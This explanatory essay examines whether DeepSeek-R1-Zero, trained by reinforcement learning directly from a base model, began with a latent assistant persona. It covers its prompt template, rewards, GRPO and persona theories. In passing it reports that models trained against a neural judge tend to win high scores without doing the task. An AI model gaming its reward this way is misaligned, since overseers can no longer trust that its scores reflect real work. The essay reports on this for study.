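# Hidden assistant framing in "zero" reinforcement learning from base models

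## What R1-Zero is and why its starting point matters

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to solve mathematics, coding and science problems by trial and error. DeepSeek took a model that had only learned to predict text, gave it problems with checkable answers, and reinforced the kinds of response that scored well. It supplied no worked solutions for the model to imitate at this stage. DeepSeek described the result in a January 2025 preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and *Nature* published a revised account on 17 September 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Whether R1-Zero learned to reason without first learning to be a chatbot depends on what the model was like before this training began.

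Language models work with tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make it better at predicting each next token in an enormous corpus. A model with only this training is called a base model, and any later training is called post-training.

A base model continues documents. Given a question, it may answer, but it may also write more questions, because the first could have come from an exam paper. Developers usually address this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further on example prompts paired with the responses they want. They then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own responses, each response receives a score, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Zero RL skips SFT and applies RL directly to a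 base model.

A persona is a character with stable traits whose words the model produces. A base model has no single persona, because its corpus contains the words of textbook authors, forum posters, villains from novels and customer-service agents, and it will write as any of them if the preceding text makes that the likely continuation. The most familiar persona is the assistant, who is polite and patient and addresses somebody called the user. SFT on dialogues is the usual way to make this persona the default, because the examples show the same helper answering thousands of different requests. At first sight, then, a model trained without SFT seems to lack this default.

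### The training run

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), this model has 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active for each token, and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The data came from plain web pages and e-books, though some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

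DeepSeek then went straight to reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues explain this choice with the hypothesis that human-defined reasoning patterns may limit what a model explores. They add in the supplement that human-written answers often leave out the reflection and checking that a learner would benefit from seeing. These reasons concern methods of solving problems, not character, so a run designed to avoid human methods may not have avoided a human-made role.

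DeepSeek wrapped every question in a prompt template, a fixed piece of text that the model continues. The template introduces a User and an Assistant, and instructs the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another.

Two rewards drove the training, and simple rules computed both:

- The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer was right. For mathematics, a program compared the model's answer with a reference answer and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For coding problems, a compiler and a set of test cases did the checking.
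- The format reward depended on whether the response put its reasoning inside the required tags.

DeepSeek added the accuracy and format rewards with equal weight. The reward signal depended mostly on correctness, but from the first step the model also earned reward for following the template, which is a small piece of instruction-following. This is slightly at odds with the introduction to the *Nature* paper, where Guo and colleagues write that the reward signal rests only on the correctness of the final answer.

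DeepSeek avoided using a neural network as the judge because, in large training runs, models tend to find ways to get high scores from such a judge without doing the task. Neither people nor models scored R1-Zero for being helpful or pleasant. The training questions were ones that rules could grade. DeepSeek's supplement lists about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 coding questions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems for its reasoning-focused training. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

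R1-Zero is a different model from the better-known DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek built both from the same base, but it first fine-tuned R1 on thousands of examples with a conversational style of thinking, and later also trained it on human preferences. R1's manner is therefore poor evidence of R1-Zero's.

### How the reward changes the model

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) uses these scores to update the model being trained, which the field calls the "policy". DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where it improved a model that had already gone through instruction tuning, a form of SFT. GRPO works on both base and instruction-tuned models, so it is not what makes R1-Zero "zero".

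The idea is to grade on a curve. For each question the model writes a group of answers, and GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second large network to predict the eventual reward from a half-finished answer. That is expensive, and it is also hard to do well when the model may revise or contradict its early steps later on. GRPO drops the second network and uses the group average as its yardstick. The score that results is the advantage:

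$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers in the group, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are.

Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a question, 4 of them are correct, and all 16 use the tags properly. The format reward is then the same for every answer and cancels out. The mean accuracy reward is 4/16 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the answers marked correct and lowers that of the rest, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

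Rare successes count for more. If only one answer of the 16 is correct, its advantage is about +3.87.

If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that the same happens when all 16 are right. The exception is when the answers earn different format rewards. For example, if the format reward is 0 or 1 and all 16 answers are wrong but 8 use the tags, those 8 get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. The model then moves toward the required layout without learning any mathematics.

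The advantage enters a larger formula. For each answer, GRPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

and averages over the group. The ratio $\rho_i$ is the probability of the answer under the updated model divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. Raising $\rho_i$ pays when the advantage is positive, lowering it pays when the advantage is negative, and the clip removes the incentive to go beyond a set band in one update. The last term is a penalty for departing from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, an earlier copy of the model. In R1-Zero's case the penalty had a small weight, $\beta$ = 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. After the first 400 steps, then, the penalty no longer pulled the model toward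 DeepSeek-V3-Base itself.

The base model therefore has a large influence on the outcome of training. GRPO can only strengthen answers that the model already produces occasionally. If a model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts, a group of 16 attempts will contain at least one success about 15% of the time. If it solves the problem on 15.6% of its attempts, this rises to about 93%. DeepSeek likewise explains in the supplement that the corpus contained a lot of mathematics and code, which let the base model generate plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning then selected and improved the good ones.

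### What the run produced

At each training step, DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or 512 answers. Over 10,400 steps, that made roughly 5.3 million. It sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so the answers at the first step were a fair sample of how DeepSeek-V3-Base responds to that template.

The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. Its two papers have 30 problems in total, each with a whole-number answer. Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that succeed, averaged over repeated attempts at each problem. Guo and colleagues report that R1-Zero's pass@1 score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. Taking the most common answer from many attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. The preprint originally gave the final pass@1 score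 as 71.0%.

The responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model checked earlier steps and tried alternatives more often. Part of this happened because DeepSeek manually doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at around step 8,200. Both the score and the response length jumped at that point.

The 15.6% score is at least as interesting here as the more often quoted 77.9%, because it was measured before any reinforcement learning. A model with no post-training produced a correct solution to a competition problem about one time in six, so it already had substantial problem-solving ability when reinforcement learning began.

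Zero RL has since become a common research method. Gibney (2025), in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, reported that other researchers were applying R1's methods to existing models and to fields beyond mathematics and coding. In July 2026, *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) described a year of considerable interest in zero RL, mostly with small models. Tang, Cao and colleagues took a trillion-parameter base model to 89.1% on the same AIME with a first stage of zero RL and the same two kinds of reward.

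Tang and colleagues also conclude that pretraining sets a rigid upper bound, and that reinforcement learning can sharpen a model within that bound but cannot take it further. If "upper bound" means the abilities the base model already shows, their measurements seem to me to support a weaker claim.

The share of problems that the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose early in training, then levelled off. Some of what the trained model did was therefore very hard to find in the base model, even with that many attempts.

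### The question, and three meanings of "zero"

Midway through its training, R1-Zero stopped partway through an algebra problem and wrote: "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then started again from the original equation. Guo and colleagues remark on the anthropomorphic tone and present the episode as showing the power of reinforcement learning. But neither reward gave the model credit for writing in the first person or flagging things to a reader.

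If R1-Zero's training run began without a persona, its behaviour shows what outcome reward, the reward for a correct final answer, produces by itself. Outcome reward would then tend to create a voice that talks itself through a problem, and we should expect that voice wherever people train models this way. If the run began with an assistant persona, the same behaviour shows how reward changes an existing character, and a different starting character might have led to a different voice with the same score. The final transcripts look alike in both cases, so we can't tell which is true without evidence about the start of the run.

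The word "zero" makes this harder to see because it covers three separate claims. It also recalls AlphaZero, the game-playing program that learned from a random start with no human games, and so suggests that all three claims are true.

The narrowest claim is that DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without an SFT stage, which is true by DeepSeek's account.

R1-Zero had human demonstrations to learn from in pretraining, though not in post-training, so the broader claim that it had none is false. DeepSeek acknowledges in the supplement that the pretraining corpus contained a significant volume of reasoning traces, meaning worked solutions. The supplement also describes R1-Zero as exploring reasoning patterns "independent of human priors", which can only sensibly apply to the reinforcement learning stage. DeepSeek is more careful in the abstract of the *Nature* paper, where it claims only that the method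 removes the need for human-labelled reasoning trajectories.

The claim that there was no persona doesn't follow from either of the other two. A model that skips SFT can still begin as an assistant if its corpus contains enough examples of assistants and its prompt calls for one. Demonstrations also don't have to supply a persona. A developer could fine-tune a base model on thousands of bare proofs, with no speaker or listener, and teach it plenty of human methods but very little character. DeepSeek's description of its training stages establishes that there was no SFT, but showing that there was no persona would require knowing how DeepSeek-V3-Base responded to the template before RL began.

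## The case that R1-Zero started without a persona

DeepSeek's claims about R1-Zero concern reasoning, but a reader can easily extend them to character. Developers usually give a chatbot its traits first through example dialogues in SFT and then through a reward for answers that people like. DeepSeek did neither with R1-Zero, and when it later wanted a model with an engaging voice, it had to write that voice into new training data. On this view, R1-Zero began as a text predictor that was given questions, and any manner it developed came from learning to answer them correctly.

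### Skipping the human examples

DeepSeek said it left out SFT because human examples can hold a model back. Guo and colleagues describe SFT as a way to fit a model's outputs to "predefined standards", and warn that narrow or biased examples can make a model worse at handling unfamiliar situations. They also suggest that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond "the limitations of current human priors" (a prior is an assumption held before seeing any evidence).

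These remarks are about methods, but the same reasoning applies to manner, because an example that teaches one usually teaches the other. A model that imitates algebra solutions written by a hundred annotators will pick up how they factor a polynomial, how confident they sound and whether they apologise for a mistake.

DeepSeek's results don't clearly show that SFT harms reasoning. R1, whose training included SFT, scored 79.8% on the AIME, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero, though R1 also had more training of other kinds. The persona argument doesn't depend on this point, because SFT could be the main source of a model's character without harming its mathematical ability.

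DeepSeek says in *DeepSeek-R1* that it also deliberately limited the template's constraints to a "structural format", with reasoning first and an answer second. It avoided telling the model to reflect or to prefer a particular strategy, because it wanted to observe the model's "natural progression". The template contains no instruction to be friendly or modest, and no sample conversation. By contrast, *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions a 2021 attempt to get an assistant out of a base model by prompting alone, using a prompt that contained fourteen earlier conversations in which the assistant had behaved helpfully.

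A defender of this view can accept that the template contains the word "Assistant". The word gives the speaker a name and a job, but a persona also needs stable traits, and the template supplies hardly any. Other researchers have also found that DeepSeek-V3-Base rarely answers a question without a template, so the model doesn't seem to have been a helper by default.

### No reward for manners

R1-Zero's reward depended only on whether the model got the answer right and used the tags. A program that compares a number with a reference answer gives the same score to a courteous solution and a rude one.

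According to Guo and colleagues, R1's training included 66,000 reinforcement learning questions about general helpfulness and 12,000 about harmlessness. Two neural reward models, which DeepSeek had trained on ranked responses, scored the answers. DeepSeek's instructions for comparing responses were to decide which of two "AI assistants" gave the better answer, and to treat a request for clarification as more helpful than a guess when the user's question is ambiguous. By contrast, R1-Zero never received such scores, and it got no reward for refusing dangerous requests or describing itself in a particular way.

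The scores DeepSeek published for each stage of R1's development fit this account. IF-Eval measures whether a model obeys explicit instructions about format, while AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard use another model to compare responses to open-ended requests. In the table, "cold start" is R1's first round of SFT, and all figures are percentages.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after cold start | R1 after reasoning RL | Final R1 |
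|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 92.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |

A few thousand examples were enough to make the base model much better than R1-Zero at conversation, though worse at math. Reinforcement learning on reasoning then raised its AIME score by 15 points, while its IF-Eval score barely changed and its ArenaHard score fell. DeepSeek concludes in *DeepSeek-R1* that this kind of training has a limited effect on scores in tests of user preference.

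That conclusion also counts against the view it seems to support, because if reinforcement learning on reasoning adds little of what these tests measure, R1-Zero's scores must come mostly from the base model and the prompt. R1-Zero scored 53.6% on ArenaHard, which is high for a model that nobody had trained to be helpful. It might have scored higher with fuller summaries, since the judging model received only the final summary of each response. The inference isn't certain, because DeepSeek measured the small effect on a model that had already been through SFT, and the same training might do more to a raw base model.

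Another gap in the reward argument is that a reward that ignores a trait doesn't remove it. In the earlier example of 16 answers, the 4 correct ones each have an advantage of about +1.73 and the 12 wrong ones about −0.58. If half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones open with a polite phrase, the two polite correct answers push the phrase up by about 3.5 in total, and the six polite wrong answers push it down by the same amount. Other things being equal, the model stays as polite as it was. If polite answers were correct more often, training would make the model more polite. So the absence of a reward for assistant traits shows that DeepSeek did not set out to create them, but it doesn't show whether they were there at the first step.

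The forum post *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* takes the reward argument further. It argues that strong reinforcement learning favours whatever strategies earn reward, whether or not they match any human-like persona, and that the idea of a persona then no longer applies. This may be true of models after long training, but R1-Zero could lose a persona during training only if it started with one.

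### The voice that DeepSeek added later

The most concrete evidence for the view is that R1-Zero's writing didn't much resemble a commercial chatbot's. Guo and colleagues report that it tended to write "we" or avoid the first person altogether, whereas R1 uses "I" more often. It mixed languages within a response, probably because its corpus was mostly Chinese and English. The summary it gave the user after its reasoning contained only the final answer.

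DeepSeek treated these habits as problems for a product. It had found that users prefer to read reasoning in the first person, so it built the cold-start dataset, a small collection of examples for fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3-Base before R1's reinforcement learning began. The procedure went roughly as follows:

1. DeepSeek gathered thousands of reasoning problems and had R1-Zero write several solutions to each, at a temperature of 1.
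2. It kept the solutions that had a correct final answer and a readable format. Software compared the mathematical expressions, and filters removed responses that repeated themselves or mixed languages.
3. Human annotators rewrote reasoning in a more natural, conversational style. DeepSeek wanted the thinking to start with understanding the problem, then go on to detailed reasoning with reflection and checking, all in the first person.
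4. DeepSeek gave these rewritten examples to a language model, which rewrote more reasoning in the same style. People then checked the results.
5. DeepSeek-V3, the company's finished chat model, refined the reasoning and translated it into the language of the question where necessary. It also wrote a full solution to replace R1-Zero's bare answer, with instructions to add no new steps and to avoid colloquial language.
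6. For very easy questions, such as 1 + 1, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the whole response by following a few samples. In one of these samples, the answer opens with "Sure! Let's solve the problem step by step."

The resulting character thinks aloud informally, then presents its work to the user in tidier prose. Much of this character came from annotators and from a model that was already an assistant, while the underlying mathematics came from R1-Zero.

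DeepSeek added more in a later round of SFT with about 800,000 examples. Roughly 200,000 of these were unrelated to reasoning, and they included a category that DeepSeek calls "self-cognition", presumably questions about the model itself. For the thinking in this part of the data, DeepSeek asked for a conversational tone and attention to who the user is and what they need, including unstated needs. In one published example, a request for a poem, the thinking starts "Okay, I need to help the user write a short poem", which states the assistant's role plainly. R1-Zero had no such examples in its post-training.

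The difference is visible in R1's behaviour. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) reproduces R1's reasoning on a child's word problem that requires adding 2 and 1. Before solving it, R1 writes, "I'm not super confident with these kinds of problems". This modesty is out of place in a model that can solve competition mathematics, and it doesn't help solve the problem. It probably came from the curated data. Marjanović and colleagues caution that R1's human-like reasoning patterns may owe much to data curation and SFT.

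Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek also acknowledge that the vivid reasoning patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and do not indicate human-like intelligence, and that such patterns may lead users to trust the model more than they should. Gibney reports that DeepSeek reduced the anthropomorphic language in its descriptions after comments from peer reviewers, which may explain why this passage is so firm.

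The cold-start work was only partly about voice. Guo and colleagues call the motive primarily product-driven, but the original preprint of *DeepSeek-R1* also cited the need to avoid an unstable early phase when reinforcement learning starts from a base model. This technical purpose makes the dataset weaker evidence of a missing persona than the product motive alone would suggest.

### How much the style can show

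DeepSeek clearly added a voice to R1. It doesn't follow that R1-Zero had none, and the stylistic evidence is weaker than it first appears.

Mathematical writing normally uses "we". Phrases such as "we obtain" and "we now show" are common in textbooks and at the whiteboard. A fully trained assistant may use "we" too. In a mathematics example from R1's fine-tuning data, which Guo and colleagues reproduce, the private thinking begins "Alright, so I'm trying to solve this problem", while the solution written for the user begins "To solve the problem, we need to find a positive integer". The thinking alternates between "I" and "we", but the solution uses only "we". If R1-Zero mostly wrote "we", it may have been writing the way models and people present mathematics to somebody else.

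R1-Zero's pronouns were also inconsistent. The "aha moment" response in *DeepSeek-R1* contains "let's start by squaring both", "We started with the equation" and "I could square both sides again". This is one response from the middle of training, and DeepSeek probably chose it because it was striking. But the claim about pronouns describes a tendency, and Guo and colleagues give no counts to show how strong it was.

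R1-Zero's language mixing also isn't evidence that it lacked a persona, because a model can have an assistant's voice and still mix languages. DeepSeek tested a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which Guo and colleagues say used the same cold-start data as R1, so it had already learned from the first-person, conversational examples. During reinforcement learning, its language consistency still got steadily worse unless DeepSeek added a separate reward for sticking to one language. We should expect mixing from a reward that checks only the answer and the tags, whether or not the model has a persona.

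The bare summaries have a similar explanation. The model had already written out its reasoning between the first pair of tags, and it gained no reward by explaining itself again in the second. A human assistant filling in a form with one box for working and another for the answer would probably also put a single number in the second box.

The self-questioning voice is better evidence for the view. Guo and colleagues counted ten reflective words, such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait", and found that their frequency rose five- to sevenfold over the run. "Wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. DeepSeek also doubled the maximum response length around that point, which may partly explain the timing. Still, R1-Zero did not start with the voice it is best known for. It could have had a quieter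 character before then that the word counts wouldn't reveal.

A deeper problem is that a model can play an assistant's role without having a chat style. Marks and colleagues define the Assistant as the character whose turn the model completes in a dialogue with a user, and they argue that a base model given such a dialogue can already work as a rudimentary assistant. By that definition, R1-Zero had the role from its first response, however curt it was. The no-persona view is much weaker if treating a stranger's question as a request and trying to satisfy it already counts as a persona. It is stronger if "persona" means a rich set of traits, such as warmth or a habit of apologising, because DeepSeek's account gives good reason to think that many of these traits in R1 arrived later.

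Outside researchers have used R1-Zero mainly as a test case for reasoning. Marjanović and colleagues take it as evidence that multi-step reasoning, self-checking and apparent flashes of insight can come purely from reinforcement learning, without supervised examples, though elsewhere they more carefully credit pretraining followed by reinforcement learning. Lewis Tunstall, a machine-learning engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told Gibney that pure reinforcement learning can clearly produce very high performance. Both conclusions could be true whether or not R1-Zero began as an assistant. A direct test of the persona claim would require asking DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero the same questions, including some with no mathematics, and comparing what persona, if any, each model seems to answer as.

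## The case that an assistant was there from the start

The opposing view is that R1-Zero had the assistant role from the start, even though it skipped the usual training for that role. A base model's prompt determines what kind of document it will continue, and DeepSeek gave DeepSeek-V3-Base a prompt that featured an assistant. Every response in the run continued a prompt of this kind.

### Reading the template

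The template in *DeepSeek-R1* has fewer than 60 words, not counting the tags and the question. It opens with "A conversation between User and Assistant." Like the heading of a script, this line makes most of the corpus irrelevant, because a novel, an encyclopaedia entry or the next question on an exam paper is unlikely to follow it. It also identifies the two speakers by role rather than by name.

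The next sentence is "The user asks a question, and the Assistant solves it." The user needs something and the Assistant supplies it. "Solves" is a slightly odd verb here, since people usually answer questions and solve problems, and it also presupposes that the Assistant succeeds. If the Assistant gave up or changed the subject, the conversation would no longer match the introduction.

In DeepSeek's template, the Assistant "thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" before answering. This wording gives the Assistant a mind and private thoughts, which matters because reasoning makes up most of what R1-Zero wrote. Marks and colleagues say it's unclear whether language models treat their written reasoning as the Assistant's own thoughts or as a separate calculation that helps produce the Assistant's words. The template explicitly assigns the reasoning to the Assistant, though a model might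 still treat it differently.

The Assistant then "provides the user with the answer". The answer is for a particular person who is waiting for it and presumably doesn't know it already, whereas a textbook solution is written for readers in general.

The template then sets out the two pairs of tags. People don't mark up their thoughts this way in conversation, so the tags may make the Assistant look more like software than a human clerk. The template ends with the user's question and "Assistant:". In a script, the text after a name and a colon belongs to that speaker, and here the model writes that text.

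The template describes a conversation in the third person and present tense, without using "you". This suits a base model, which may not follow a command. The words "user" and "assistant" appear four times each, counting the two labels at the end. "Assistant" is capitalized the first two times and lowercase the third, so it serves as both a name and a job.

The template's description of the Assistant would fit a human teaching assistant about as well as a chatbot. The template doesn't contain the word "AI" or the name of a product or company. It doesn't describe the Assistant as helpful, harmless, honest or friendly, or indicate that the Assistant may refuse a request or ask what the user meant.

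DeepSeek's training prompt includes some content, because it describes a user and an assistant who works for that user. DeepSeek's claim to have avoided "content-specific biases" is therefore fair only for problem-solving methods.

### The reward applies only after the label

In reinforcement learning, the trained model is a rule for producing responses in a given situation. If $c$ is the template, $q$ the question and $o$ the response, the probability of a response is

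$$\pi_\theta(o \mid c, q) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(o_t \mid c, q, o_{<t})$$

The right-hand side is the product of each token's probability, given the template, the question and the tokens already written. DeepSeek's formula for GRPO conditions only on $q$, but DeepSeek inserted every question into the template during training, so the model is always responding to the template as well as the question.

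GRPO raises or lowers the probability of the model's response given the prompt. The think tags are part of the response, so the model had to write them itself, and it received the format reward when it did. Rewarded responses therefore kept the split between private thought and public answer that the template attributes to the Assistant.

DeepSeek put the Assistant label in the prompt, so R1-Zero didn't generate it. All 16 responses in a group followed the same label, and the advantage depends only on differences within the group, so the presence of the label could not raise or lower any response's advantage. The reward therefore never taught R1-Zero to be the Assistant. It also had no direct way to discourage that role, and every token it reinforced was in the Assistant's turn.

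Before the first update, the word "Assistant" in the template can influence the model only through what the model learned about it in pretraining. Later in the run, its ordinary meaning may stop mattering. If the label never changes, the model may come to treat the whole template as a trigger for solving problems, and a random string of digits in the same place might eventually work just as well.

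Putting text in a prompt sets the model's place within a document, while fine-tuning on the text changes which documents the model predicts. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, illustrates this with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. If the list is in the prompt, the model will predict 64 next with near certainty. If developers instead fine-tune the model on the list and then give it an empty page, it won't predict 64 straight away, but it will quickly start predicting the sequence once the counting begins.

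R1-Zero's training template placed the model in a conversation, and the reward changed what it wrote there. In this training, DeepSeek used only that conversation format, but the same parameters produce all of the model's text, so the training could also have changed what it writes in other contexts.

Marks and colleagues give examples from Anthropic's Claude models that point in opposite directions. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat formatting, it continued the text as if the sentence were part of a data file for a programming notebook, much as a base model might, instead of writing a poem. In this example, the assistant seems confined to its usual chat format.

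In the other example, Marks and colleagues wrote a user message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless dice problem if a coin landed heads and a request to help poison a city's water supply if it landed tails. The message broke off just before the result, still in the user's turn. The model completed it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 versions of the test, the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically gave each outcome about a 50% chance. The trained assistant's preferences had apparently affected text that the assistant wasn't supposed to be writing.

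Both Claude models had extensive training as assistants, so neither example measures a model like R1-Zero. But they do affect how to test it, because if R1-Zero wrote like a base model without the template, that wouldn't rule out a persona when the template is present.

### Assistants made by prompting

Developers were prompting base models to act as assistants years before DeepSeek wrote its template. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could perform a task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, and OpenAI supplied a sample chat prompt that introduced a conversation with an AI assistant and listed a few of its good qualities. Askell and colleagues say that observations like these about large language models motivated their use of prompts.

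The researchers wanted an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless (HHH), and they tried the simplest method first. They took models with up to 52 billion parameters that had only been pretrained, and put about 4,600 words of text before each user's request. This text consisted mostly of fourteen invented conversations between a person and an assistant. Two of the researchers wrote the conversations without much planning, before anyone had designed the tests.

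jareddk posted the prompt's text publicly in *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*. It begins by introducing "a series of dialogues between various people and an AI assistant", then describes the AI as trying to be helpful, polite, honest, sophisticated, emotionally aware and "humble-but-knowledgeable". In the first conversation, somebody asks whether it's important to add salt when making spaghetti. The assistant checks what they mean, explains how salt affects taste, says it isn't sure whether salt matters under a sauce, and suggests cooking two small pots to compare. In another conversation, the assistant warns that its memory of a 1996 election in Bangladesh is "a bit hazy".

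According to Askell and colleagues, a model given a suitable prompt will adopt the "style and persona implicit in the prompt" and mostly keep to them. Their best evidence is that the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour, even though none of the fourteen conversations in the prompt shows the assistant refusing to help with something dangerous. The models had no such refusals to copy, so they seem to have inferred what sort of character was speaking and extended it to new situations.

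The models also wrote the human's side of the conversation. In one set of tests, Askell and colleagues had to stop them from writing the human's next message, typically something like "Thanks! This looks great!"

DeepSeek's template belongs to the same family, but it is much thinner:

| | Prompt of 2021 | R1-Zero's template |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 4,600 words | Fewer than 60 words |
| Who answers | An "AI assistant" | An "Assistant" |
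| Stated traits | Helpful, polite, honest and others | None |
| Sample conversations | 14 | None |
| Thinking before the answer | Not mentioned | Required |

This thinness makes it hard to apply the result to R1-Zero. Askell and colleagues tried a shorter prompt with a single conversation, and the workers who compared the models seemed to find them worse with it. They didn't try the models with no prompt, because such models would be "very unlikely to keep to the format of the dialogue". Going by these 2021 results, a template with no sample conversations might produce a poor assistant, or one that mixes up its role with the user's.

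Two things had changed by the time of R1-Zero. DeepSeek's base model was far larger, and Askell and colleagues had found that larger models benefited more from the prompt, presumably because they are better at recognising what it implies. In addition, an AI that chats helpfully about any subject was largely an invention in 2021, so the prompt had to explain it, whereas DeepSeek collected its data after such assistants had become common, and some of its web pages contained their answers. One word might therefore have been enough to introduce the assistant, depending on how much the base model had learned about assistants from its corpus.

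Askell and colleagues also showed that a prompted character doesn't have to stay in the prompt. They trained a copy of each model to write, without the prompt, what the original would have written with it. They call this context distillation. For a fixed prompt $C$, it minimises

$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

which measures how far the copy's predictions, made without $C$, are from the original's predictions with it. In head-to-head tests, workers preferred the prompted model to the distilled one only about 53% of the time. So a developer can move most of a prompted assistant into a model's parameters without collecting any new examples of good behaviour. DeepSeek didn't do this to R1-Zero. It kept the template in place for the whole run, so the model always had its role in front of it.

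### Two theories of the assistant character

A base model can take on the role of an assistant when prompted, but this doesn't explain what happens to the role when training begins. Two recent theories address that question, and both treat the assistant as a character that a language model writes.

According to the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set out in 2026, pretraining teaches a model a range of possible characters. These include many guesses about what "the Assistant" might be like, such as helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training then works like evidence. Training the model to give response $y$ to request $x$ makes characters who would plausibly say $y$ more likely and other characters less likely.

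A simple formula captures the idea. If $k$ stands for a character, then

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_k p(k \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, k)$$

so the chance of a response is the average over characters, weighted by how likely each one is in that context.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could apply to an outcome reward. Suppose R1-Zero's template initially produced a careful assistant half the time and a careless one the other half, and that the careful one solves 30% of AIME problems and the careless one 1.2%. The average is 15.6%, which is R1-Zero's score at the start of training. About 96% of the correct answers (0.15/0.156) come from the careful assistant. Reinforcing correct answers would therefore strongly favour the careful assistant, even though the reward program only compares final answers. The careful assistant's other traits, including its manners, would become more common too.

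This is a picture of the mechanism, not a description of GRPO's arithmetic. Marks and colleagues think it would be somewhat too strong to treat all fine-tuning as only an update of this kind. But the picture explains why the theory doesn't require an SFT stage. Rewarded solutions to algebra problems are evidence about the Assistant, just as example dialogues are.

Narrow training can have broad effects on a character. Marks and colleagues describe a model trained to use archaic names for birds. When asked about other subjects, it could answer as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for example by claiming that the United States has 38 states. For R1-Zero, the question would be what sort of character writes pages of careful mathematics for a stranger and gets it right.

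The theory also allows post-training to teach new behavior. No character in the pretraining corpus knows Anthropic's format for operating software tools, so post-training has to teach it. According to the theory, the model learns that the Assistant knows this format. R1-Zero's tags and frequent use of "wait" could be similar additions to the character.

Marks and colleagues argue that we should expect training to reuse characters because that's easier than building something new. Almost all post-training is a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and it usually rewards things that a knowledgeable person might plausibly say. R1-Zero's template put its training in this dialogue form. The training also mostly rewarded things a person might say, since people do solve mathematics problems in words, though few write thousands of tokens of reasoning in two languages. A game-playing program that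 starts from random parameters has no characters to reuse.

The theory is weak here because it can accommodate almost anything R1-Zero wrote. Marks and colleagues accept that behaviour very different from that of any human or fictional character would count against it. But they also attribute some strange behaviour to a model playing the Assistant badly, such as when Claude Haiku 4.5 says that 3 + 5 = 8 is incorrect and then immediately reverses itself. R1-Zero's mixed languages and bare answers could likewise be an assistant played badly, so it is hard to say what would have shown that there was no assistant. The theory makes an early persona plausible, but R1-Zero's transcripts can't do much to confirm that there was one.

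The other theory comes from *the void* (nostalgebraist, 2025), an essay about how thinly developers originally described the assistant. According to a reader's summary in *Jan's Shortform*, the essay argues that early models had to predict the words of a helpful AI when their training data contained no such AI. The prompts and the HHH training left most of the character undefined. Later, text about real chatbots entered new training data, and each generation of models learned from it what an assistant is like.

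In comments on *the void*, nostalgebraist adds that most or all of the noticeable qualities of today's assistants were either chosen by people at an early stage, perhaps without much thought, or generated by the models to fill in what people had left out. In nostalgebraist's view, developers are always "making some guy with some set of traits", whether or not they think of it that way.

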